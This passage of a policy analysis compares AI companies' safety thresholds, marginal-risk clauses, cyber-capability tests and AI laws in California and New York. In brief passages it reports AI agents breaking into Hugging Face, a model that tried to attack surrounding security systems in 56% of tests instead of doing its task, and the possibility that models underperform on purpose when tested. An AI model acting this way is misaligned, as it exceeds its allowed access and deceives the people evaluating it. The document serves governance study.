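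OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks covers models that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or can automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. The Critical level, which GPT-6 Astra reached in 2026, requires a model to act much more independently and against better-protected targets. Google DeepMind also covers cyber misuse. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations among its threats, but version 3.0, released in February 2026, removed them as a separate category.

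Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview two months later suggests the company had a risk tolerance for cyberattacks, but its main safety policy no longer contained a threshold for them. If OpenAI and Anthropic tried to agree on a cyber threshold, Anthropic would first have to write a definition, while OpenAI could start from one it had already published.

The thresholds for automated AI research differ in how much acceleration they require. One of Anthropic's tests is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computation each year and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level is whether developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that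 equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. If AI tripled the pace of progress, that could meet Anthropic's test but not OpenAI's. However, the baselines differ, and both companies have a second test based on whether AI can do the work of human researchers.

OpenAI has the stricter response once a model crosses its threshold, promising to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's plan for this threshold consists of ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, better attacks on its own safeguards and published reports with outside review, but does not include a halt. Anthropic's threshold may be easier to cross but have milder consequences, so a negotiator who compared only the thresholds would misjudge which company is stricter.

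The companies also differ on how serious a harm must be to count. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A cyberattack that cost $10 billion would therefore count under the framework but not under OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic gives no figure for "catastrophic risk" but offers examples, including existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems.

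The least-strict-member rule can narrow the list of dangers a common framework covers as well as loosen its limits. If the three companies included only the dangers all their main policies cover, the framework would address chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research. It would omit cyberattacks, which were at the center of the Fable dispute, because Anthropic has no separate threshold for them. It would also omit harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind covers but OpenAI dropped from its main framework in 2025.

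### How each company accounts for its rivals

OpenAI's framework has an explicit marginal-risk clause, which applies if another leading developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that this has happened, it may lower its own safeguards for that type of danger if it judges that doing so would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

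Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when OpenAI announced it. They focused on a sentence in which OpenAI said it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions in the framework are much tighter than that sentence suggests, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them, and it does not define a meaningful increase.

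Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary release decisions. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including any public evidence of how other companies protect their models. OpenAI does not apply the marginal-risk clause's conditions to this step, but it promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so outsiders might still learn that a rival's model influenced a decision.

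Google DeepMind takes a less definite position. It states in its framework that its measures will reduce risk effectively for society only if other relevant organizations provide similar protection. A partner can learn from this why Google DeepMind wants others to join, but not which safeguards it would keep if they refused.

Anthropic changed its approach most. In the first version of its policy, in 2023, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic says it had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Since version 3.0, it has listed its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

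At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use the developer's models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive. Anthropic itself promises projects and reports that might help it meet this standard, but does not promise to meet it. At the lower biology threshold, by contrast, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections, and it expects but does not guarantee that it will continuously meet the industry standard.

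Anthropic also aims to follow the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This is a conditional commitment of the kind Heitzig and colleagues propose, except that it is not legally binding and nobody calculates which combination of promises would take effect. OpenAI's clause allows weaker safeguards after a rival's lapse, whereas Anthropic offers stronger ones if its rivals adopt them too. However, Anthropic had weakened its unconditional promise before making this offer.

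The condition may be hard to satisfy. Anthropic's industry recommendations call for strong arguments that a model is safe, but the company admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment. Two companies could both be willing to follow the recommendations, yet each doubt that the other was doing so. Anthropic would prefer independent bodies, and eventually regulators, to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate.

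An agreement could also lower its members' security costs. At the highest thresholds, Anthropic bases the security it recommends on the strongest likely attackers outside a credible safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to guard against one another stealing their models. If a government with skilled hackers joined and the others could trust it to comply, every member might need somewhat less protection. Strict members therefore have a reason to want broad participation, even from those that pose little danger as developers.

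### From one lax release to weaker safeguards

An invented example shows how marginal-risk clauses could spread the effects of one lax release. Three careful companies have filters that stop 90% of criminal attempts to misuse their models. Criminals make 400 attempts a year, so 40 succeed. A fourth company then releases an equally capable model with filters that stop only 50%. Some criminals switch to it, so it receives 250 of the 400 attempts and each careful company receives 50.

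The careful companies all have marginal-risk clauses. One after another, they decide that filters stopping 60% of attempts are enough, because those filters are still more protective than the newcomer's.

| Stage | Share of attempts stopped by the three careful companies | Successful attempts per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lax release | 90%, 90%, 90% | 40 |
| After the lax release | 90%, 90%, 90% | 140 |
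| First company relaxes | 60%, 90%, 90% | 155 |
| Second company relaxes | 60%, 60%, 90% | 170 |
| Third company relaxes | 60%, 60%, 60% | 185 |

The lax release causes most of the harm, adding 100 successful attempts, and the careful companies then add another 45. Each careful company raises the total by only 9–11%, which it might not consider meaningful, but together they raise it by about a third. A clause requiring companies to count one another's relaxations would prevent some of this further increase.

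The effect of weakening filters depends on how easily criminals can switch models. If they had all moved to the lax model, 200 attempts would succeed whatever the careful companies did, so weaker filters at those companies would add no successes. If the attempts had stayed evenly spread across the four companies, the relaxations would raise successes from 80 to 170. Before using a marginal-risk clause, a company should therefore find out how many of its would-be misusers have left.

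The companies may also find it hard to restore their old safeguards. Suppose the newcomer improves its filters until they stop 60% of attempts. Any company that went back to stopping 90% would annoy more legitimate users with false alarms than its rivals would. OpenAI's clause would require it to keep its safeguards stronger than the newcomer's, but perhaps only slightly, and sets no condition under which OpenAI must return to its original level.

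If every careful company used such a clause fully, the laxest developer would roughly determine how strong everyone's safeguards were. This resembles the least-strict-member rule, except that the laxest developer would have this effect without joining any agreement or even taking part in the talks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also notes that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards collectively.

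### Whether one company's restraint is wasted

The companies defend such provisions by arguing that a company that holds back alone may achieve little and lose its influence. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

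The four-organization example partly supports the claim that a pause would not reduce total risk. If the strictest organization stopped work, the combined yearly chance of catastrophe would fall only from 1.31% to 1.30%. If its customers then moved to the laxest organization and raised that organization's risk by a tenth, the combined chance would be 1.40%. But if the laxest organization stopped and nobody replaced it, the chance would fall to 0.31%. The argument is therefore sound only for a company that is safer than the rivals who would replace it. Any company can believe it is safer, and outsiders have little means of checking if its framework lacks a measurable risk tolerance.

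Even where a pause would be pointless, a company could keep its safeguards while it continues to develop models. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the work it monitored. This could put a developer at a disadvantage, but a much smaller one than stopping work would.

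The defense is also weaker for accidents than for misuse. A rival's lax filters can make a company's own filters less useful. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, stronger isolation at OpenAI could have prevented the damage, however careless other developers were. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause nevertheless covers AI self-improvement as well as biological and cyber risks. A rival's poorly controlled self-improving system would be a reason for OpenAI to protect itself better, but it would not make OpenAI's own system safer.

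The claim about influence has better evidence. GovAI says company frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. Companies also learn from one another. OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that its criteria for choosing which dangers to track drew on Meta's framework. A company that fell far behind might lose some of this influence.

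However, Anthropic gained much of that influence with a policy that included a promise to pause. Companies that copy a strict policy may also copy a weaker one. A company that relaxes its safeguards to remain influential should therefore weigh the risk that others will relax theirs too.

A leading company can apparently pause briefly without losing its position. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer. It resumed that run on August 28 and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. This single case cannot show what would happen to a company that paused for a year while its rivals continued.

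### Whether a company has invoked such a clause

No company appears to have publicly invoked a marginal-risk clause. If OpenAI used its clause as written, it would have to say so. It had an obvious opportunity to use the clause when it released Astra, since rivals also had models with strong cyber abilities. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) justifies the release by the company's own safeguards and does not mention the clause.

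OpenAI tightened its safeguards with Astra at a time when competition might have tempted it to loosen them. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI at first limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

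The clause may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it classified Astra under the existing definition two weeks after announcing the rewrite.

Companies can also use marginal-risk reasoning without such a clause. Anthropic did so in the Fable dispute when it pointed to what other public models could do, though it did not use the argument to weaken its safeguards. But a government that accepted this argument from one company would find it hard to reject from a less careful developer.

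A company can also rewrite its framework before a rival does anything. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise in February 2026 because it expected others might proceed without strong safeguards. It explained the change publicly, but it did not have to wait for a rival to release a model with lax safeguards or show that its own safeguards would remain stronger than a particular rival's.

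## Translating company thresholds into a common measure

Companies that want to negotiate a shared limit first need to know whose limit is stricter. That is hard to tell for cyberattacks, because Google DeepMind's threshold refers to added harm, OpenAI's refers to what a model can do, and Anthropic has none. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common floor and a shared way to measure whether a model has reached it. They give floors for cyberattacks and automated AI research, but found too little evidence to set a numerical floor for biological weapons.

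### Expected harm and release conditions

For misuse, Anterola and colleagues use expected harm per year as the common unit. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year (N), the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm per success (h). They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI:

added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

They add up the results for all types of attack and multiply the total by a number that depends on how the model is released. The number is 1 for public access and much less than 1 for access limited to vetted customers. It is 2 for downloadable weights, because anyone can copy the model and strip out its safeguards.

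In this example with invented figures, criminals make 1,000 extortion attempts a year against small firms, 5% succeed, and each success costs $2 million, for a yearly harm of $100 million. A new public model raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 8%, which adds $92 million and brings the total to $192 million. Downloadable weights would double the added harm to $184 million, while limiting access to vetted customers, with a multiplier of 0.01, would reduce it to just under $1 million. If the members of an agreement accept at most $10 million in added harm, the developer has to cut exposure to about 11% of the level under public access.

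This method makes the release condition part of the threshold. The same model can be acceptable for vetted customers but unacceptable as a download, and a threshold based on capability alone would treat both releases the same.

### Where the figure of 1.5% comes from

Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to a model with the abilities of Mythos Preview. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and divide it among ten types of attack, from phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure. For each type, they assume how many attempts AI would add and how many of those would succeed.

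| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

They compare these sums with a $1 billion benchmark from California's AI safety law, SB 53. Dividing $1 billion by $67.9 billion gives about 1.5%, so a developer would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure that comes with public access. A benchmark of $500 million would lower the 1.5% target to about 0.7%.

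The multiplier is the product of four shares, with leakage, for example through stolen weights, added to it. The four shares are how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can use it, and how often they escape detection. Four controls that each let through 35% would together let through 1.5%, which sounds achievable. But leakage of 1.5% would use up the whole allowance, however good the four controls were.

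The 1.5% rests on parameters that Anterola and colleagues assumed, and they describe it as a target for auditors rather than a finding about any real safeguard. The $500 billion estimate has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and that uncertainty alone moves the target between 7.4% and 0.74%. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they cite no source for the release multipliers. Access for vetted customers falls below the benchmark in the table, but it would exceed it if the true multipliers were a little over three times the assumed ones.

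The calculation also leaves out most of the help that AI could give to existing criminals, because it applies the higher success rates only to the attempts that AI adds. In the invented example, it would count only the 200 new attempts at 8%, so the added harm would be $32 million instead of $92 million. For six of the ten types of attack, Anterola and colleagues assume that AI-assisted attempts succeed more often than ordinary ones. If existing attackers reached the same rates, the added harm would be about $164 billion and the target would be about 0.6%.

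The model also leaves out defenders' use of AI, and this omission makes the target too strict. About 73% of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders prevented three-quarters of that harm, the total would fall to $30.7 billion and the target would rise to about 3.3%. The exact percentage changes with the assumptions, but public access remains far above the benchmark under every variation here.

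Companies do not yet publish figures that an auditor could compare with such a target. The closest is probably the 91.5% refusal rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. If the remaining 8.5% were the model's exposure, a model with Mythos Preview's abilities would add about $5.8 billion of harm. But attackers can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried five times would get through 36% of the time. OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky, so many attackers may never get five tries. A refusal rate does not show how much criminal work gets done in the end, which an auditor would need to know.

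### The first complete run

The proposed cyber floor uses a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test in which models attempt a simulated 32-step attack. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had similar results on this test in the spring of 2026. The test provides a common measure because every model faces the same network with the same budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), and testers can count the steps each model completes. A model reaches the floor when it completes all 32 steps at a rate testers can distinguish from zero. Its developer would then have to strengthen its safeguards.

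No model had completed the test before 2026. Anterola and colleagues list 2 complete runs out of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 out of 10 for Mythos Preview. AISI first reported 3 out of 10 for Mythos Preview, and the figure rose to 6 when AISI tested a newer version of the model.

The common floor would have required both companies to act at the same point. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 at its "High" level and introduced safeguards that its framework linked to that level. Mythos Preview did better on the test, and Anthropic restricted it even though no cyber threshold required the company to do so.

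However, the floor has little to do with the harm calculation. In the model, public access to an AI system that has never completed a run already adds $49.9 billion of harm a year, about fifty times the benchmark. The figure is $55.9 billion with GPT-5.5's results and $67.9 billion with Mythos Preview's. The test results therefore lower the exposure target only from 2% to 1.5%. To stay below the $1 billion benchmark, the members would need a much earlier trigger.

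Anterola and colleagues accept that the floor does not depend on the dollar figures, and justify it instead by the visible change from no complete runs to some. That is a reasonable way to choose a capability threshold, and it is convenient for negotiators because nobody has to defend a number. But it means that the cyber floor does not come from the three steps Koessler and colleagues describe for converting a risk threshold into a test.

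### Whether the statistical rule adds anything

To keep a single lucky run from deciding whether a model has reached the floor, Anterola and colleagues base the rule on a confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the observed results. The floor applies when the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, which is standard for small samples, is above zero.

Requiring the lower end of a 95% interval to be above zero is the same as requiring at least one success. The lower end is the success rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of getting at least as many successes as were observed. With no successes, it is zero by definition. With one success in ten runs, it is the rate L for which 1 − (1 − L)¹⁰ = 0.025, or about 0.25%. One success in any number of runs gives a lower end above zero, so a single lucky run still triggers the rule.

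Requiring one success is a reasonable rule, because one genuine success proves that the model's true success rate is above zero. Members who want more evidence could, for example, require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 5%, which takes three successes in ten. GPT-5.5 would have been a borderline case under that rule. OpenAI's report lists two successes, which give a lower end of 2.5%, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports three, which give 6.7%.

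The number of runs matters more than the interval. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten runs and a 92% chance in fifty. Anterola and colleagues would fix the number in advance, which prevents a developer from stopping early. The members would still have to choose the number, and a developer that expects its model to be near the floor will prefer a small one.

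Failures in a small number of runs are also weaker evidence of a low success rate than they seem. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists several models with no successes in 10 or 15 runs as having a success rate below 5%. But ten failures in a row are compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. Testers would need 59 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

The result also depends on how much computation the model may use. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to improve further with a larger one. A model that fails at 100 million tokens might succeed for an attacker willing to pay for more. A fixed budget makes models comparable, but its size also determines how strict the floor is. As prices fall, the members would have to raise the budget to keep the floor in line with what attackers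 can afford.

### How soon the floor goes out of date

Two newer OpenAI models soon beat AISI's hardest test network, which had stronger security than this test and no deliberately planted way in, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive had expected it to last "a lot longer".

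A floor can remain valid after models have passed it. If completing the 32-step test was a good reason for safeguards in April 2026, it still is. But the test no longer separates the leading models from one another, so it cannot show which of them need stronger safeguards. It may increasingly identify smaller developers' models instead, as they reach the level the leading models had in April.

Anterola and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They propose a series of floors, with the 32-step test at the bottom, the ability to discover flaws independently in the middle, and complete attacks on well-protected targets at the top. The top floor still needs an agreed test, and AISI's new network would be an obvious candidate. By that measure, models went from the bottom floor to the top in a few months, about as long as AISI needed to build a single new test. Mythos Preview completed the bottom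 test in April. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, about six weeks after the proposal appeared, has now passed the likely top one.

The December result is a limited measure of danger. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no defenders responded to the attacks, and that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was also small and had no real users. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, gave a different answer about the top floor, finding that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both results may be right, because "hardened" can mean different things. Companies therefore have to define a common floor by a particular test, since a description such as "well-protected" would let each company choose a test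 that its model fails.

Rapid progress also affects the harm formula. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168. At that price, the number of attempts may depend more on computing budgets than on the number of criminals. Anterola and colleagues calculate added attempts as a fraction of today's number, but acknowledge that the resulting estimate could be far too low for models that work alone.

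Members of an agreement would need to prepare the next test before models pass the current one. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that trend. Even at the February rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, so an annual review would be too slow. If adding a harder test requires unanimity, the least strict member can block it. Members could avoid this by letting an outside body replace the test and deciding only which safeguards each level requires.

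### Why biology has no number

The same formula applies to biological weapons, with casualties instead of dollars. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of completing each one. Current AI models mostly help with stages that depend on information, while other stages require materials and practical skill. If a model raised the chance of completing an information stage from 50% to 100% but the chance for one physical stage stayed at 1%, the attack's overall chance of success could not exceed 1%.

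This is less reassuring if attackers have several ways past the difficult stage. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27%. Laboratory automation may also turn some practical obstacles into problems that information can solve. Anterola and colleagues therefore consider the physical barriers real for now but expect them to weaken.

Anterola and colleagues could not put numbers on the stages because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is nothing to compare an estimate with. Even carefully collected expert judgments therefore remain untested. For cybercrime, by contrast, analysts can compare estimates with breach reports and insurance claims. The researchers also looked for but did not find a test that covers the whole process, that several organizations have validated, and on which models do not already score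 close to the maximum.

The existing trials are hard to interpret. A controlled study by the research organization RAND in 2024 found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with and without the AI models of the time. In Anthropic's later trials, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Testers then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results were reported without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be due to chance. A model might also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability.

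Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future floor. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The floor would apply if AI at least doubled the chance of success at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, and if the help came at the difficult stages. No one has yet collected the experts' estimates for those stages. Until then, an agreement could still require all members to run the same trials and publish the results, which would supply some of the evidence.

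### A break in the pace of research

Automated AI research has no single path to harm, so Anterola and colleagues measure how fast AI is improving instead. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The rate of progress between two of a company's leading models is the difference in their scores divided by the time between their releases. A company reaches the floor if this rate is at least five times its historical trend over at least three months.

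By this measure, Mythos Preview did not reach the floor. It scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier. That is a rate of about 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16.4.

The floor follows the least-strict-member rule. Anterola and colleagues looked for the "minimum common denominator" of the thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. OpenAI's threshold is five times the normal pace of progress, which they assume has to last three months. That would produce 1.25 years of progress in a quarter of a year, a gain of one extra year. Anthropic's threshold of twice the normal pace adds the same amount over a full year. They chose OpenAI's version because a model has to be more capable to reach it, so a company that accepts Anthropic's version should accept OpenAI's too.

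If Mythos Preview's pace had lasted a year, it would have passed Anthropic's doubling threshold but stayed far below the common floor.

A company that progressed steadily at four times the trend for a whole year would never reach the floor, even though it would gain three extra years of progress, three times as much as the floor is meant to catch. A limit of one extra year of progress within any twelve months would catch both cases. But it would be stricter than OpenAI's threshold, so OpenAI's existing promise would no longer cover it.

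The measure has other weaknesses. A company can lower its apparent rate by delaying a release, since the same gain is then spread over more time. If Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back for another 134 days, the rate would have halved. The floor also reacts late, because a model's score reflects the work that went into building it, not the research it will later speed up. Faster progress may also come from more computing power instead of automation. Anterola and colleagues reply that a sudden acceleration deserves more caution whatever its cause, because defenses have less time to adapt.

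### What the laws in California and New York require

The $1 billion benchmark comes from SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that escapes its developer's or user's control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

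The benchmark in the harm calculation therefore differs considerably from the legal one. Anterola and colleagues add up the harm from all attacks in a year, most of it from small frauds. None of those frauds would count under SB 53, because each is too small and a person usually directs them. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the first difference and use $1 billion only as an order of magnitude. A company could exceed their benchmark many times over without creating a catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

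SB 53 also specifies the size of a catastrophe but sets no limit on its probability, and a risk threshold needs both. A large developer has to follow only the thresholds in its own framework. As with the Seoul pledge, two companies could therefore comply while accepting very different probabilities of the same catastrophe. A company may loosen its thresholds if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

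The law nevertheless offers a way to enforce a common floor. If every company copied the floor into its own framework, California could penalize any company that ignored it. A company could later remove the floor, but it would have to do so publicly. Brookings estimated that the law covers about five to eight companies, so a small agreement could include nearly all of them. The agreement would not bind a government that uses the models, since SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

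SB 53 treats already available information more strictly than the marginal-risk clauses in company frameworks do, though it does not forbid those clauses. It excludes information that people can find in a similar form elsewhere, but only if the other source is not an AI model of the same general kind. A developer therefore cannot argue that its model poses no catastrophic risk because a rival's model gives the same answers.

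New York's RAISE Act changed before it became law. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* noted that the bill used a narrower standard, requiring the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues gave the same definition of catastrophic risk for both states, with the same limits of 50 people and $1 billion, though the two laws did not produce a common threshold.

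California can also act against a company under older laws. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which have no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion. These laws may make companies more careful, but courts usually apply them after the damage, and a company cannot easily use them to work out in advance how much risk is too much.

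### What a shared scale can settle

With a common unit, members can see which disagreements they could narrow with evidence. In the invented extortion example, a member that expected 6% of AI-assisted attempts to succeed instead of 8% would allow 23% of public exposure instead of 11%, and better data could change that estimate.

A member that agreed on 8% but accepted $30 million of added harm would allow 33%, and better data would not change its limit. The same is true of the $1 billion benchmark. With the figures for Mythos Preview, a member that accepted $5 billion would allow 7.4% of public exposure, and one that accepted $100 million would allow 0.15%.

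Some value judgments are easy to miss because they look like technical details. The biology floor would apply when the 90th percentile of the simulated results shows a doubling, so a one-in-ten chance of serious help is enough to trigger it. A less cautious member would prefer the median. Using expected harm is also a value judgment, because it treats 10,000 frauds of $100,000 each as equal to one attack that costs $1 billion. SB 53 treats them very differently, and so would a government that worries mainly about disasters.

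A member that wants a looser limit can also argue for lower estimates. If it persuades the others that cybercrime costs $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion, the allowed exposure rises from 1.5% to 7.4%. It would gain the same increase by openly demanding a limit of $5 billion. Outside assessors would protect better against this if they set the estimates before anyone knew what limit the members would use.

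## Governments' promise of shared thresholds after the Seoul summit

In May 2024, a day after sixteen companies in Seoul promised to set their own thresholds, governments at the same summit promised to work on common ones. Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the point at which an advanced model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The United States, the UK and India signed. China joined the discussions but is not among the signatories the UK government listed in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

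The UK government described this as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds", but the ministers did not commit to adopting a threshold or to using the same one, and they gave no numbers. They also did not name anyone to write the proposals or attach any consequence to missing the date.

The thresholds the governments had in mind would leave open the hardest question, which is how much risk is acceptable once safeguards are in place. Suppose a new model would raise the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack by 2 percentage points without safeguards and by 0.2 points with them. Two countries share a threshold in the Seoul sense, since both consider an increase of more than 1 point without safeguards severe, so both insist on safeguards. The first accepts a remaining risk of 0.5 points and approves the release, while the second accepts only 0.1 and blocks it.

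The ministers agreed on two examples of severe risk. One was a model that meaningfully helps terrorists or other non-state groups obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model that evades human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They did not list cyberattacks, which caused the dispute over Fable 5 two years later.

### From Paris to New Delhi

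At the Paris summit, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, a policy organization of mostly rich democracies, held a discussion on thresholds with AI companies, the EU AI Office and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. Some participants doubted that anyone could set precise risk thresholds for a technology that changes so fast and has so few past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The organizers' open questions included how to measure each type of threshold, how to build consensus and what to do when a model crosses a threshold. The ministers had hoped to have proposals on roughly these questions by then.

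About 60 countries signed the main declaration of the February 2025 Paris summit, but the United States and the UK declined. The declaration set no common threshold. The February 2026 summit in New Delhi focused on access to AI and its economic benefits. The United States signed that summit's declaration, which also set no common threshold.

More governments joined the discussion that summer. Within about six weeks, G7 leaders met AI executives in Évian and the UN brought its 193 members together in Geneva for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) recounts. But a common threshold was still a proposal in July, when the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished an opinion article advocating one, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). The Seoul signatories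 have apparently not adopted a common threshold since.

### The OECD's survey of experts

A few months after the Seoul summit, the OECD asked experts what thresholds should look like. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that 166 of the 379 people invited took part (about 44%). Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were outside AI researchers. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

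| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Different harms should have different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonized | 1.14 |
| Thresholds should be at least partly quantitative | 0.62 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should automatically rule out deployment | 0.00 |
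| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted countries to harmonize their thresholds, but they preferred several thresholds for different harms and levels of risk to a single number. This preference fits a tiered approach better than either of the other two rules. The experts also wanted panels of companies, governments, academics, civil society and affected people to set the thresholds (1.08).

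The experts agreed less about what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. They thought companies should examine a model more closely if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49), but on average they did not support an automatic ban. Schuett and colleagues attribute this lack of support mainly to unreliable methods for estimating risk. The experts also agreed that it was unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a given level of capability (1.13). A government that wanted a binding limit could therefore cite the survey to support outside verification, but not to support a rule that stops a release.

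Participants from companies differed from the others on some points that matter for an agreement. On average, they leaned against separate thresholds for models with downloadable weights (−0.42), while the other participants leaned in favor (0.52). They were also less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). These averages are rough because only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector.

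A public consultation on the OECD's website drew 45 participants, three of whom had also taken the survey. Twenty-six participants wanted compute thresholds to complement other types of threshold, and 25 called training computation an imperfect proxy for risk. Thirteen discussed risk thresholds, and one objection was that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

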